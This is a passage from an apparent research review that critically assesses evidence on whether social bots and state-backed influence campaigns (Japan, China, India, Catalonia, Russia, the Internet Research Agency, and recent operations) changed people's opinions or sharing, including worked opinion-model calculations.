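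In the largest cascades, coordinated accounts directly reached about 10% of users, while the researchers' simulations suggested that the best placement would reach about 60%. The researchers say the campaigns used too few accounts, about 1% of users in those cascades, when the best placement would need about 30%. They also say the accounts were poorly positioned, because a second algorithm did much better with the same number of accounts. Across all cascades, the coordinated accounts' influence scores looked much more like those of accounts placed at random.

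An operator could never match this benchmark, because it requires knowing in advance who will repost whom. The comparison with random placement also hides something. If k of the n users in a cascade are coordinated and their positions are random, the expected number of ordinary users they reach is

k(n − k)/n

By chance, 10 coordinated accounts in a cascade of 1,000 users would reach about 10 people, or 1%. If the researchers' rough figure of 10% is right, coordinated accounts in the largest cascades did about ten times better than chance. Most cascades are small, so small cascades dominate the overall comparison. Di Marco and colleagues conclude that coordinated accounts may matter less than expected. This is reasonable for the typical cascade but less certain for the few that reach thousands of people.

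### Silence, similarity and recommendations

Simulations avoid the problem of missing data because the researcher controls everything in them. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated the spiral of silence, the theory Morales used to explain what happened in Venezuela. Each simulated person, or agent, holds an opinion and hears from its neighbours in a network. It speaks when it is confident enough that others agree and otherwise falls silent, while bots always speak.

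Even without bots, the simulated network settled on a single visible opinion, and the best-connected agent's opinion won 60% to 70% of the time. In a highly polarised population, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the network could reverse the outcome in two out of three cases.

A simpler version shows why polarisation matters. Suppose 100 people all hear one another, and each speaks only if at least half of the voices agree. If 52 support one side and 48 the other, the 48 go quiet. Add five bots to the smaller side and it has 53 voices against 52, so the larger side goes quiet instead. With a 60 to 40 split, it would take 21 bots to do the same. A few bots can therefore determine which side goes quiet when the sides are nearly equal and people can't tell bots from neighbours. Nobody in this model changes their mind, so the bots affect only what people are willing to post.

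Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, added bots to a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each agent in the model has a list of traits, such as opinions on different subjects. The chance that one agent influences another equals the share of traits they have in common, and an influenced agent copies one more of the other's traits. In the simulations, bots with little direct contact with people spread their views further than active, well-connected ones.

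A bot can spread a view through a person only while that person's friends still listen to them. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on four of five traits, which gives Ana an 80% chance of influencing Ben. A bot that rarely reaches Ana might change one of those four traits, leaving a 60% chance that she will influence him. A bot that reaches her constantly might change three, leaving a 20% chance. If people behave like this, finding little contact between bots and humans doesn't show that bots have little effect.

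Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, made nearly the opposite assumption about similarity. They simulated 100 people and one bot, whose opinion never changed, on a platform where software chose what each person saw. Opinions ran from 0 to 1. The chance that a person engaged with a post equalled the distance between its opinion and their own, so people engaged more with posts they disagreed with. Anyone who engaged then moved towards the post's opinion or, if they and the post leaned the same way, became more extreme. The recommendation software learned from past behaviour which posts would attract engagement.

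The average opinion moved by 5% when the bot was present. Only two or three people engaged with the bot at any step, but nearly everyone ended up with a different opinion than in a run without it. The researchers started both runs from the same random numbers, so they attribute all the differences to the bot. But any extra participant would have changed who saw what, and those changes would have led to more differences later. Adding one ordinary person instead of the bot would have shown how much of the change was specific to bots.

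The researchers call the bot's influence indirect because no person was connected to it. However, the recommendation software showed people the bot's posts and they engaged with them, so much of the effect came from exposure through recommendations. When the researchers changed the rule so that people preferred posts close to their own views, they found that the results might be sensitive to that choice. Recommendation software also differs between platforms and over time, so the simulation is better evidence that bots could influence people this way than of how much they do.

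Two other simulations examine where an operator should place bots. In *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), agents have limited attention and prefer good content. Connecting bots to enough of the network mattered more than making their posts eye-catching, and targeting random users did more damage than targeting the most popular ones. This result conflicts with the strategy Shao's team saw, in which bots mentioned users with many followers. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024) simulates bots that back different sides of an argument and can't be converted. Bots that split in the same proportions as the humans barely changed the outcome. Bots that backed only a minority view kept its following stable.

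### A worked example of an opinion model

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues combined a simulation rule with real networks. Each user has an opinion θ between 0 and 1. When someone the user follows posts a message with opinion X, the user's opinion becomes

new θ = (1 − w)θ + wX

Here w is how much one post moves the user. It shrinks over time as people become set in their views, and it is zero for "stubborn" users, a group that includes all bots. In the long run, each remaining user settles at an average of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often those accounts post:

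θᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼθⱼ / Σⱼ λⱼ

where λⱼ is the posting rate of account j.

In a small invented network, 1 stands for strong nationalist views and 0 for strong opposition to them. Ana and Ben follow each other and post twice a day. Both follow Carla, a stubborn moderate with an opinion of 0.2, who posts four times a day. With no bot, Ana and Ben both end up at 0.2. Now Ana alone follows a bot with an opinion of 1 that posts four times a day. The equations are

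A = (2B + 4 × 0.2 + 4 × 1) / 10

B = (2A + 4 × 0.2) / 6

which give A = 0.54 and B = 0.31. Ben has moved 11 points although he never sees the bot. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions about the bot.

| Bot | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 posts a day, each counting as much as a person's | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 40 posts a day, each counting as much as a person's | 0.91 | 0.44 |
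| 4 posts a day, each counting a tenth as much | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Because w does not appear in the final equations, a post that moves people by 1% leads to the same result as one that moves them by 50%, just at a different speed. Ana's starting belief makes no difference to the result either. The model treats a bot's post as having the same pull as a friend's, and the last row shows that dropping this assumption removes most of the effect.

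Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues applied the model to three Twitter datasets, two of which they added after the paper first appeared. They estimated users' opinions from the text of tweets and calculated where those opinions would settle with and without the bots.

| Discussion | Users | Bots | Effect of bots on the average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential debate, 2016 | 77,563 | 396 (0.5%) | From 0.58 to 0.43, away from Trump |
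| Brexit, 2018–19 | 104,755 | 5,854 (5.6%) | Almost none |
| Yellow Vest protests in France, 2019 | 40,456 | 4,874 (12.0%) | Large shift towards the protesters |

The first result is surprising because most of the 396 bots supported Trump. The researchers attribute it to posting rates, as the median anti-Trump bot posted 475 tweets and the median pro-Trump bot posted 318. When they gave every user the same posting rate, the bots moved the average slightly the other way, from 0.23 to 0.25. Assuming equal rates also moved the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, more than twice the shift that all the bots together caused in the first result.

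The French result also depends heavily on a modelling choice. The researchers classed only 1,973 users as stubborn, based on their extreme opinions, but classed every bot as stubborn. Stubborn accounts determine everyone else's final opinions in the model, and most stubborn accounts were bots.

In support of the model, the researchers show that its predictions correlate with the opinions people expressed, at 0.43 in the debate data and 0.78 in the other two datasets. But homophily would produce such a correlation even if nobody influenced anybody. Another problem is that the bot detector flags accounts that often repost others but are rarely reposted themselves, while the model assumes that people find these accounts as persuasive as any other.

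*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* applies the same measure to each day of a later Twitter discussion. Bots had the most impact on days with politically charged events. Bots that promoted QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, had less impact per account than other bots, probably because most of their followers already agreed with them. This fits the evidence on homophily, but both results depend on the same assumption about how persuasive a bot's post is.

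### Assumed and measured influence

Simulations often assume much larger effects than any the field experiments found. In Pescetelli's model, a person at 0.4 who engages with a bot at 0.8 moves to about 0.73 under the standard Bayesian formula for combining two opinions. That is a shift of a third of the scale from one encounter. On live platforms, Askari's bots did not detectably change what people reposted, and one automated reply did not reduce insults on Reddit overall.

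Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the opinion model, people always move towards the accounts they follow, but in Bail's experiment, Republicans who followed a liberal bot for a month became more conservative. The number of sources may also matter, as Mønsted's results suggest, but in the opinion model four posts from one bot have the same effect as one post from each of four bots.

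The comparison between experiments and simulations is limited because most experiments delivered a handful of messages, while the simulations let influence build up through friends until it stops changing. A modeller could allow for this by using an experiment to set the weight of a bot's post and reporting results after a fixed number of weeks. Most of these simulations also predict opinions, which can change without leading to a repost.

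The models would fit LLM-driven bots even less well, because the simulated bots hold one fixed view and don't adapt to the people they meet. If a modeller represented a swarm of LLM-driven bots as more bots with higher posting rates, the opinion model would predict near-total conversion, as it does for Ana when the bot posts 40 times a day. That prediction would come from the averaging rule, not from evidence about how people respond to such bots.

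Axelrod's model suggests a different danger. An LLM-driven bot could share a user's tastes, dialect and most of their opinions, and differ on only one subject. By the model's rule, people would listen to it, and those it persuaded would still be similar enough to their friends to pass the message on. Retweet networks would be a poor way to detect this because many newer bots comment on other people's posts, and a comment that persuades someone leaves no trace in a cascade unless that person reposts it.

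## Nationalist and state-backed campaigns

Governments, parties and their supporters have used automated accounts to promote national pride, hostility to foreigners or loyalty to a leader. Most studies of these campaigns count the accounts and analyse their posts, which shows where the bots were. Few have much evidence about the people who saw the posts, which researchers need to tell whether the bots changed what people shared. For example, radical right politicians lost the most followers in Twitter's 2018 purge, but that doesn't show whether the bots led anyone to share their posts more. In some countries, activity that looked automated turned out to be the work of people.

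### Japan

In *Japan's 2014 General Election* (2017), Schäfer, Evert and Heinrich examined the December 2014 election, which Prime Minister Shinzō Abe's conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won with a campaign focused on the economy. Schäfer recalls in *Japan's Shift to the Right* (2022) that the team set out to analyse political debate on Twitter, not bots. They noticed that the same messages kept recurring and at first filtered them out as noise.

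According to FAU's *Are bots a danger for political election campaigns?* (2018), an account from the researchers' own university, the team collected more than 540,000 tweets from just before and after the vote. Nearly 80% were copies or near-copies of 3,722 originals, an average of more than 100 copies each. The team searched for repeated text instead of scoring accounts, so the result does not depend on a classifier such as Botometer.

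The researchers sorted the copies into five patterns. They attributed three to a campaign for the LDP, one to another group of right-wing activists, and one to users who merely behaved like bots. Schäfer thinks the accusation of being "anti-Japanese" linked far-right activists, who often opposed Abe, with more moderate nationalists who supported him.

The 80% figure counts reposts by people as well as by bots, so it isn't the proportion of tweets that came from bots. Schäfer cites estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Japanese internet users actively post right-wing messages. If 50,000 of them had each copied or reposted nine messages, they would have produced more copies than the dataset contains. The researchers also have other reasons for suspecting bots, including the names of many fake accounts. But a method that finds repeated text can't distinguish a bot's copies from those of the people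 it influenced, so it can't by itself show whether bots changed what people shared.

The shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. Schäfer cites a count of articles in two right-leaning magazines that used the word for "anti-Japanese". The count rose from two in the late 1980s to 52 between 2005 and 2009, so nationalists were using the word long before bots spread it in 2014.

Schäfer's 2022 article goes further, arguing that the LDP's online methods contributed decisively to Japan's shift to the right, though he says the evidence of the party's involvement is circumstantial. His best-documented case is Dappi, an account that attacked opposition politicians and had 170,000 followers by November 2021. Botometer did not rate it as a bot or find an unusual number of bots among its followers. A lawsuit brought by two of the politicians revealed that a small internet company ran the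 account, and journalists found that the company had done work for the LDP. The account posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. and rarely at weekends. Dappi was therefore a troll account in this report's terms, apparently with a large human audience.

Nationalist content could also have spread in Japan without bots. In *Japanese conservative messages propagate to moderate users better than their liberal counterparts*, Yoshida and colleagues (2021) analysed 129.6 million tweets from 2019 and 2020 that contained the word "Abe". Moderate users were more likely to have mutual follows with conservative accounts than with liberal ones. Conservative tweets used more emotional words and sounded more like moderate ones. Schäfer adds that, in a study Twitter commissioned, the company's ranked timeline gave LDP content twice the reach of content from the main opposition party. Bots, human networks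 and ranking software could each explain why nationalist messages spread widely, and the 2014 data can't show how much each contributed.

### China

Bolsover and Howard (2018), in *Chinese computational propaganda*, expected to find bots working for the Chinese state. They collected 1.5 million comments by 815,776 users on posts by 26 of Weibo's largest official news and information accounts during the Spring Festival of 2017. Only 145 users wrote 100 or more comments, and none of these users appeared to be automated. One of the most active used most of their comments to attack other users, so the researchers suspect trolling.

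This test would have missed a large network whose accounts each commented once or twice. The researchers also collected comments at least two weeks after each post appeared, by which time Weibo could have deleted some automated ones. But their finding fits the work of King, Pan and Roberts, who used leaked files from a local propaganda office and concluded that government employees wrote pro-government posts as part of their regular jobs, which would leave the state with less need for bots.

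Bolsover and Howard found plenty of automation on Twitter, which China blocks, but it was used against the government. They collected almost 1.2 million tweets with China-related hashtags from February to April 2017. The 100 most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Twitter had suspended 18 of these accounts by the time the researchers examined them, and the researchers judged the other 82 to be automated. Half of the 100 posted content against the Chinese state, and none posted in its favour.

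One group of 22 accounts commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, each posting an average of 118 tweets a day through a Japanese automation service. Another group of 22 publicized the collapse of a metals exchange in which about 220,000 people had lost money. These accounts posted from ordinary phone apps. The researchers include them in the total of 82 but say they can't be sure software ran them.

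Eleven of the Tiananmen accounts wrote almost 90% of the tweets that used the Chinese hashtag for "human rights", which gives a rare hint about how people responded. Bolsover and Howard see this as bots dominating a conversation, but it also means that few people joined in, since anyone who reposted one of these messages with its hashtag would have appeared among the other 10%. People may have read the messages without daring to share them, because public support could be dangerous for a user in China.

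Bolsover and Howard warn that prominence in a hashtag is not the same as influence, because Twitter users at the time mainly saw posts from accounts they followed. They suggest that the Chinese state may have avoided bots on Twitter partly because bots have little effect. Their data cover early 2017, and investigators have since linked several large networks on the platform to China.

A study of human users on Weibo provides a comparison with bots. *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes how Ji Yeon Hong and colleagues analysed more than 8 million posts and comments by celebrities and their fans from 2019, the year of the anti-government protests in Hong Kong. They used machine learning to identify nationalist messages. When fans posted more of them, celebrities later posted more too, but celebrities' messages had little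 measurable effect on fans. The pattern appeared only among celebrities and fans who generally agreed with the government.

Hong interprets this as celebrities responding to what their fans want to hear. Like the Brexit data on bots and humans, the result shows that one group's activity predicts the other's later activity, and it has a similar weakness. Fans may react faster than celebrities, whose posts often pass through managers. If both were responding to the same news from Hong Kong, fans would appear to lead even if neither group influenced the other. The researchers studied patterns before and after the protests began, which helps, but neither the University of Michigan summary nor Brown University's *Hug fans or follow celebrities?* describes an outside event that changed only the fans' behaviour.

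If Hong is right, nationalism can grow on a platform through ordinary users with little automation, so a surge in nationalist posts is poor evidence that bots caused it. The finding also suggests that bots posing as fans could press a celebrity to post something that millions of people would then see. Bolsover had earlier found that 30% of the accounts acting as opinion leaders in the spread of news on Weibo were fake, so some of the apparent fans may be fake too, though Hong's study was not designed to test for this.

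### India

India's 2019 election shows how easily organized people can look like bots. That February, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online manipulation, reported that small numbers of extremely active accounts had pushed rival hashtags that either welcomed Prime Minister Narendra Modi to the state of Tamil Nadu or told him to go back. As in Japan, the evidence concerned who produced the traffic.

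Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Trend Alert*, studied where such hashtags came from. They joined 600 WhatsApp groups that supported Modi's Hindu nationalist party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and read the messages. They found 75 campaigns in which organizers sent members a hashtag and a list of ready-made tweets to post. The campaigns produced hundreds of nationwide trends on Twitter during the election. Volunteers posted the tweets, but organizers controlled the text centrally.

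From Twitter data alone, the volunteers would have been hard to tell from a botnet. Many accounts posted the same sentences with the same hashtag at about the same time, the pattern Schäfer's team looked for in Japan. Researchers could identify the cause only because they had seen the volunteers' instructions. The Japanese accounts weren't necessarily run by volunteers, but repeated text alone can't show whether they were automated.

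Unlike most studies of bots, this one has clear evidence that people shared nationalist content and a plausible explanation, which is that an organizer they trusted asked them to. The effect of the resulting trends is less clear. Users who saw a hashtag on Twitter's trending list may have joined in, but measuring that would require separating the volunteers' tweets from everyone else's and estimating how many outsiders would have tweeted about the subject anyway.

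### Catalonia

In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico collected tweets about Catalonia's October 1, 2017 independence referendum, posted from September 22 to October 3. The abstract reports nearly 4 million posts by almost a million users, while the methods section reports 3.6 million by 523,000. Their classifier labelled nearly one in three users as bots, and these accounts wrote 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.

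The researchers then concentrated on users with strong ties, where one had both reposted the other and replied to or mentioned them. These users formed two groups of about 6,300 each, one in favour of independence and the other mostly against it. Humans were 1.8 times as central to this network as bots, but bots directed most of their activity at the best-connected humans. The researchers conclude that bots bombarded supporters of independence with violent content.

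The paper's title uses the word "exposure", but the researchers did not measure how many people saw posts because of the bots' reposts. About 19% of all interactions went from bots to humans, and 74% of those were reposts. When a bot reposts a politician, the politician's message reaches the bot's followers, but the politician sees nothing new. The bots could have raised repost counts and helped hashtags to trend.

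The negative tone of the bots' posts is also weak evidence of who ran them or why. Bots' interactions with humans had the same average tone as humans' interactions with one another, negative among supporters of independence and positive in the other group. The researchers also read 2,413 tweets and found that the bots mainly promoted headlines from popular news accounts. Spanish police used force against voters on the day of the referendum, so posts from any bots that shared the news would have turned negative then.

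One result suggests that people did not follow the bots. Among supporters of independence, one cluster of hashtags, around a phrase meaning "they are beasts", came only from bots. The researchers treat this as a sign that bots achieved "social contagion", but that would require people to adopt these associations, and their posts would then have appeared in the cluster too.

The strongest hint that people responded to the bots is that humans in the independence group directed almost 100 times as many interactions at bots as humans in the other group. Many of these may have been reposts. But the study had no comparison with what these users would have shared without the bots, and independence supporters may have had more accounts on their side worth reposting, whether automated or human.

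### Russia at home and in the war against Ukraine

*Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) examined how pro-government bots on Russian-language Twitter responded to a domestic opposition that organized online. It found that between 2015 and 2018 the bots reacted more strongly to opposition figures' online activity than to street protests. An earlier study by the same group estimated that, on most days in 2014 and 2015, bots wrote more than half of the tweets from accounts active in Russian politics.

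The 2022 study found that human users influenced bots, but it does not explain how people behaved. Reactive bots like these can post more when people do without causing people to post. The bots may even have kept some critics quiet, as Morales thinks Maduro's bots did in Venezuela.

There is some evidence on how people responded to pro-Russian messages about the war in Ukraine that began in February 2022. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022) collected 349,455 Twitter messages posted from February to July 2022 with hashtags such as #IStandWithPutin, excluding messages that used the hashtags to criticize Russia. About 251,000 were reposts. They say the messages reached 14.4 million users, but this is the number of people who followed the accounts that posted them. Nobody knows how many of those followers saw the messages.

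Botometer labelled 20.3% of the accounts it could score as bots. These accounts posted 20.8% of the original tweets, close to their share of accounts, and 25.7% of the reposts. The excess was modest, although the researchers call the bots' role disproportionate. Bots received 17.5% of the likes.

Humans rarely reposted bots, unlike in Shao's study of low-credibility articles, where they often did. Both humans and bots mostly reposted humans. The researchers conclude that bots struggle to get people to spread pro-Russian messages widely, and think the bots instead worked by drawing attention to real supporters and pushing hashtags onto Twitter's front page. That's possible, since #IStandWithRussia was among the top trends on March 2 and 3, 2022. But the researchers chose the hashtag because it had trended, and they did not estimate whether it would have trended without bots.

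These results depend on Botometer's labels, and the researchers' check on them is weaker than they say. They ran a second tool, Bot Sentinel, on 2,661 accounts. Botometer flagged 25.3% of these and Bot Sentinel 26.5%, and the researchers take the similar totals as a sign of accuracy. However, the tools gave the same verdict on only 61.9% of individual accounts. If each had flagged accounts at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on

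0.253 × 0.265 + 0.747 × 0.735 = 0.616

or 61.6% of accounts. The tools therefore agreed hardly more often than chance. Bot Sentinel looks for abusive accounts of all kinds, so some disagreement is natural, but in that case it can't confirm that the accounts flagged by Botometer were bots. If many weren't, the finding that humans rarely reposted "bots" says little about automation.

Botometer also returned no score for 37.5% of the accounts. The researchers attributed this to Twitter's moderation, which suggests that the platform had already removed some of the most obvious bots.

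The accounts' locations suggest but do not prove that the campaign was aimed at particular countries. On March 2, when the United Nations voted to deplore the invasion, about 42% of the messages came from India, which abstained. Bots made up 20.3% of accounts in countries that abstained, 16.6% in those that voted for the resolution and 14.9% in those that voted against it. Many bots were also created at the start of the invasion. But many people in India sympathize with Russia and distrust the West, and the Indian accounts mostly discussed the war with one another. The volunteers of 2019 had also shown that Indian users could create a trend without bots.

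Pro-Russian messages were also a small part of the English-language conversation. Using a matching set of hashtags, the researchers found 9.8 million pro-Ukrainian messages, 28 times the number of pro-Russian ones. The average pro-Ukrainian tweet received 6.6 reposts, compared with 3.4 for a pro-Russian one.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, ran the best-known foreign campaign on social media, which is also the one people most often attribute to bots by mistake. It paid staff to write posts as fictional Americans before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Geissler and colleagues note that it relied mainly on trolls and less on automated accounts.

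A person running an account can answer a question, notice which jokes work and change the subject when the news changes, which the scripted bots of 2016 could not do. If IRA accounts influenced people, we could therefore conclude little about a bot that reposts a hashtag. If they had no effect, cheaper automated accounts would seem less likely to influence people, though bots can inflate counts on a scale that a few hundred employees can't match. LLM-driven bots fall somewhere between the two, because they can converse like the IRA's staff and be run in large numbers like scripted accounts.

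In January 2018 Twitter said it was notifying 677,775 people in the United States who had followed an IRA account, or had reposted or liked one of its tweets, during the election period. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitter had raised the number to 1.4 million by the end of the month and had linked 3,814 accounts to the IRA. Twitter added that most engagement involved only a few of these accounts, which matches the dominance of @TEN_GOP in the study by Babutsidze and Vincileoni.

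People did share IRA content, but the IRA designed it to please them. A conservative who reposted a fake Tennessee Republican might otherwise have reposted a real one. The number of people notified combines followers, likers and reposters, and doesn't measure how much sharing the IRA added. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group in Washington, argues that the IRA's election interference was secondary to promoting Russia's geopolitical interests and deepening existing divisions in the United States.

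### What happened to the people exposed

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (Bail and colleagues, 2020) used data from Twitter to identify which of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats surveyed in late 2017 had interacted with IRA accounts. Bail and colleagues had surveyed these people twice, a month apart, for their experiment with bots that reposted opposing views.

Bail and colleagues found no evidence that interacting with Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and Twitter behaviour, such as which political accounts people followed. People who interacted with the IRA tended to use Twitter heavily, care a lot about politics and have like-minded networks. Bail and colleagues suggest that the IRA failed to change people because most of those it reached were already polarized. They stress that a study of late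 2017 cannot show what happened before the 2016 election, and one month is too short to detect slow changes.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the election itself. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans repeatedly and collected the posts that had been available in those people's Twitter timelines during the eight months before the vote. They used Twitter's list of IRA accounts to find the Russian posts. This method comes closer to measuring real exposure than a record of replies or reposts, because it includes people who read a post and did nothing, but it can't show which posts they read.

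Eady and colleagues studied exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and most of the exposed users were strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Exposure was concentrated among people who already supported Donald Trump, so it could have changed few votes.

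Exposure was so concentrated that the study included very few heavily exposed people (one percent of 1,500 is 15), and it could not have detected a moderate effect on them. The null result is better evidence about the far larger number of people who saw a few posts or none, and that group matters more for an election.

The newest and largest study, Kokavka and Grinberg's *Who is falling for foreign influence?* (2026), covers more than the IRA. It linked 664,744 registered US voters to their Twitter accounts by name and location, followed them from 2017 to 2021, and looked for contact with 84,385 accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-sponsored influence operations. These accounts include both automated and human-run ones.

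About 25,000 of the voters (3.8%) had directly followed at least one of these accounts. In the weeks around the 2020 election, only about 130 (0.02%) followed one that was still active. Kokavka and Grinberg attribute the drop to Twitter's removals, which is plausible because a suspended account can't post. But the list contains only accounts that Twitter found, so the true figure for 2020 would be higher if Twitter was slower to find the newest ones.

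Exposure was about as concentrated as in 2016, with 1% of voters receiving 73.2% of the operations' political content. Followers of the accounts were older than other voters (48.9 years on average, compared with 41.4), followed many accounts and tweeted more. Some may have followed back any stranger who followed them, as many people did with the student-built bots in Mønsted's experiment. Republicans were less likely to follow these accounts, although they had been more exposed to the IRA in 2016. The difference may be because many of the followed accounts came from Iran, China and Turkey.

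The operations aimed at politicians and other prominent users, but 95.9% of their content that reached voters came through other ordinary voters in the panel. Even among people who directly followed one of the accounts, the typical person received more than 99% of the content this way. The researchers had matched panel members to voter records, so most of these intermediaries must have been real people. This is good evidence that people passed on state-backed content, and that the list of accounts a person follows is a poor measure of their exposure to it.

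This is weaker evidence that the operations changed what people shared. Accounts that gained followers tended to post about American politics and lifestyle, while similar accounts that gained none focused more on foreign affairs, such as Iran and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Much of the relayed content may therefore have resembled what these voters already posted. The researchers estimated the flow from a 10% sample of tweets and warn that people may not have seen all the content available from their networks.

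| Study | Attitudes | Behaviour | Was change measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues, 2017 | Political views and feelings about the other party | Political accounts followed | Yes, over one month |
| Eady and colleagues, 2016 | Political positions and polarization | Voting, as reported in surveys | Yes, across the campaign |
| Kokavka and Grinberg, 2017–2021 | None | Following and relaying state-backed accounts | No comparison of sharing with and without exposure |

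None of the three studies tested whether exposure made someone share more. The two that looked for change measured other outcomes, and the one with data on sharing had no estimate of what people would have shared without exposure. An unchanged attitude doesn't rule out an effect on sharing, because a committed partisan can repost twice as many slogans without becoming any more partisan. The Brexit data are consistent with this, since people responded mainly to bots on their own side. A few people receive most of the content, which limits persuasion more than sharing because those people are also among the most active posters.

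### Operations aimed at Americans since 2022

Researchers could once measure a campaign's audience soon after a platform removed it. On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave a group of outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. Likes are only a rough guide to sharing, and some people must have read tweets they didn't like, but the networks failed to attract much of an audience.

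*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The researchers tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches. Someone who looks up a story has at least noticed it, but they may be searching because they doubt it, and a search doesn't pass the story on to anyone else.

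Most of the evidence about the effects of the latest Chinese campaigns is expert judgement. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reports that accounts from the long-running Spamouflage operation were posting divisive content before the midterm elections of November 2026. One account, which presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, had more than 200,000 followers, and its original owner may have lost or sold it. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told Tang there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thinks the network has been more effective at silencing people, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

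The suspected Chinese network that X announced in late August 2026 drew far more attention, although only about 200 of its 200,000 accounts had posted about data centres and electricity prices. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) points out that such announcements used to come with data that outsiders could check. She warns that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*", and that some networks with alarming numbers of accounts turned out to have almost no audience.

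Both of X's published figures count accounts and don't measure how many people saw their posts. A first step would be to count how many people outside the network reposted the 200 accounts, since reposts from within it could have inflated the totals. Even that count would not show influence, because rising electricity bills had already given Americans a reason to complain about data centres. Researchers would also need a difference-in-differences comparison of people who had and had not seen the accounts' posts.
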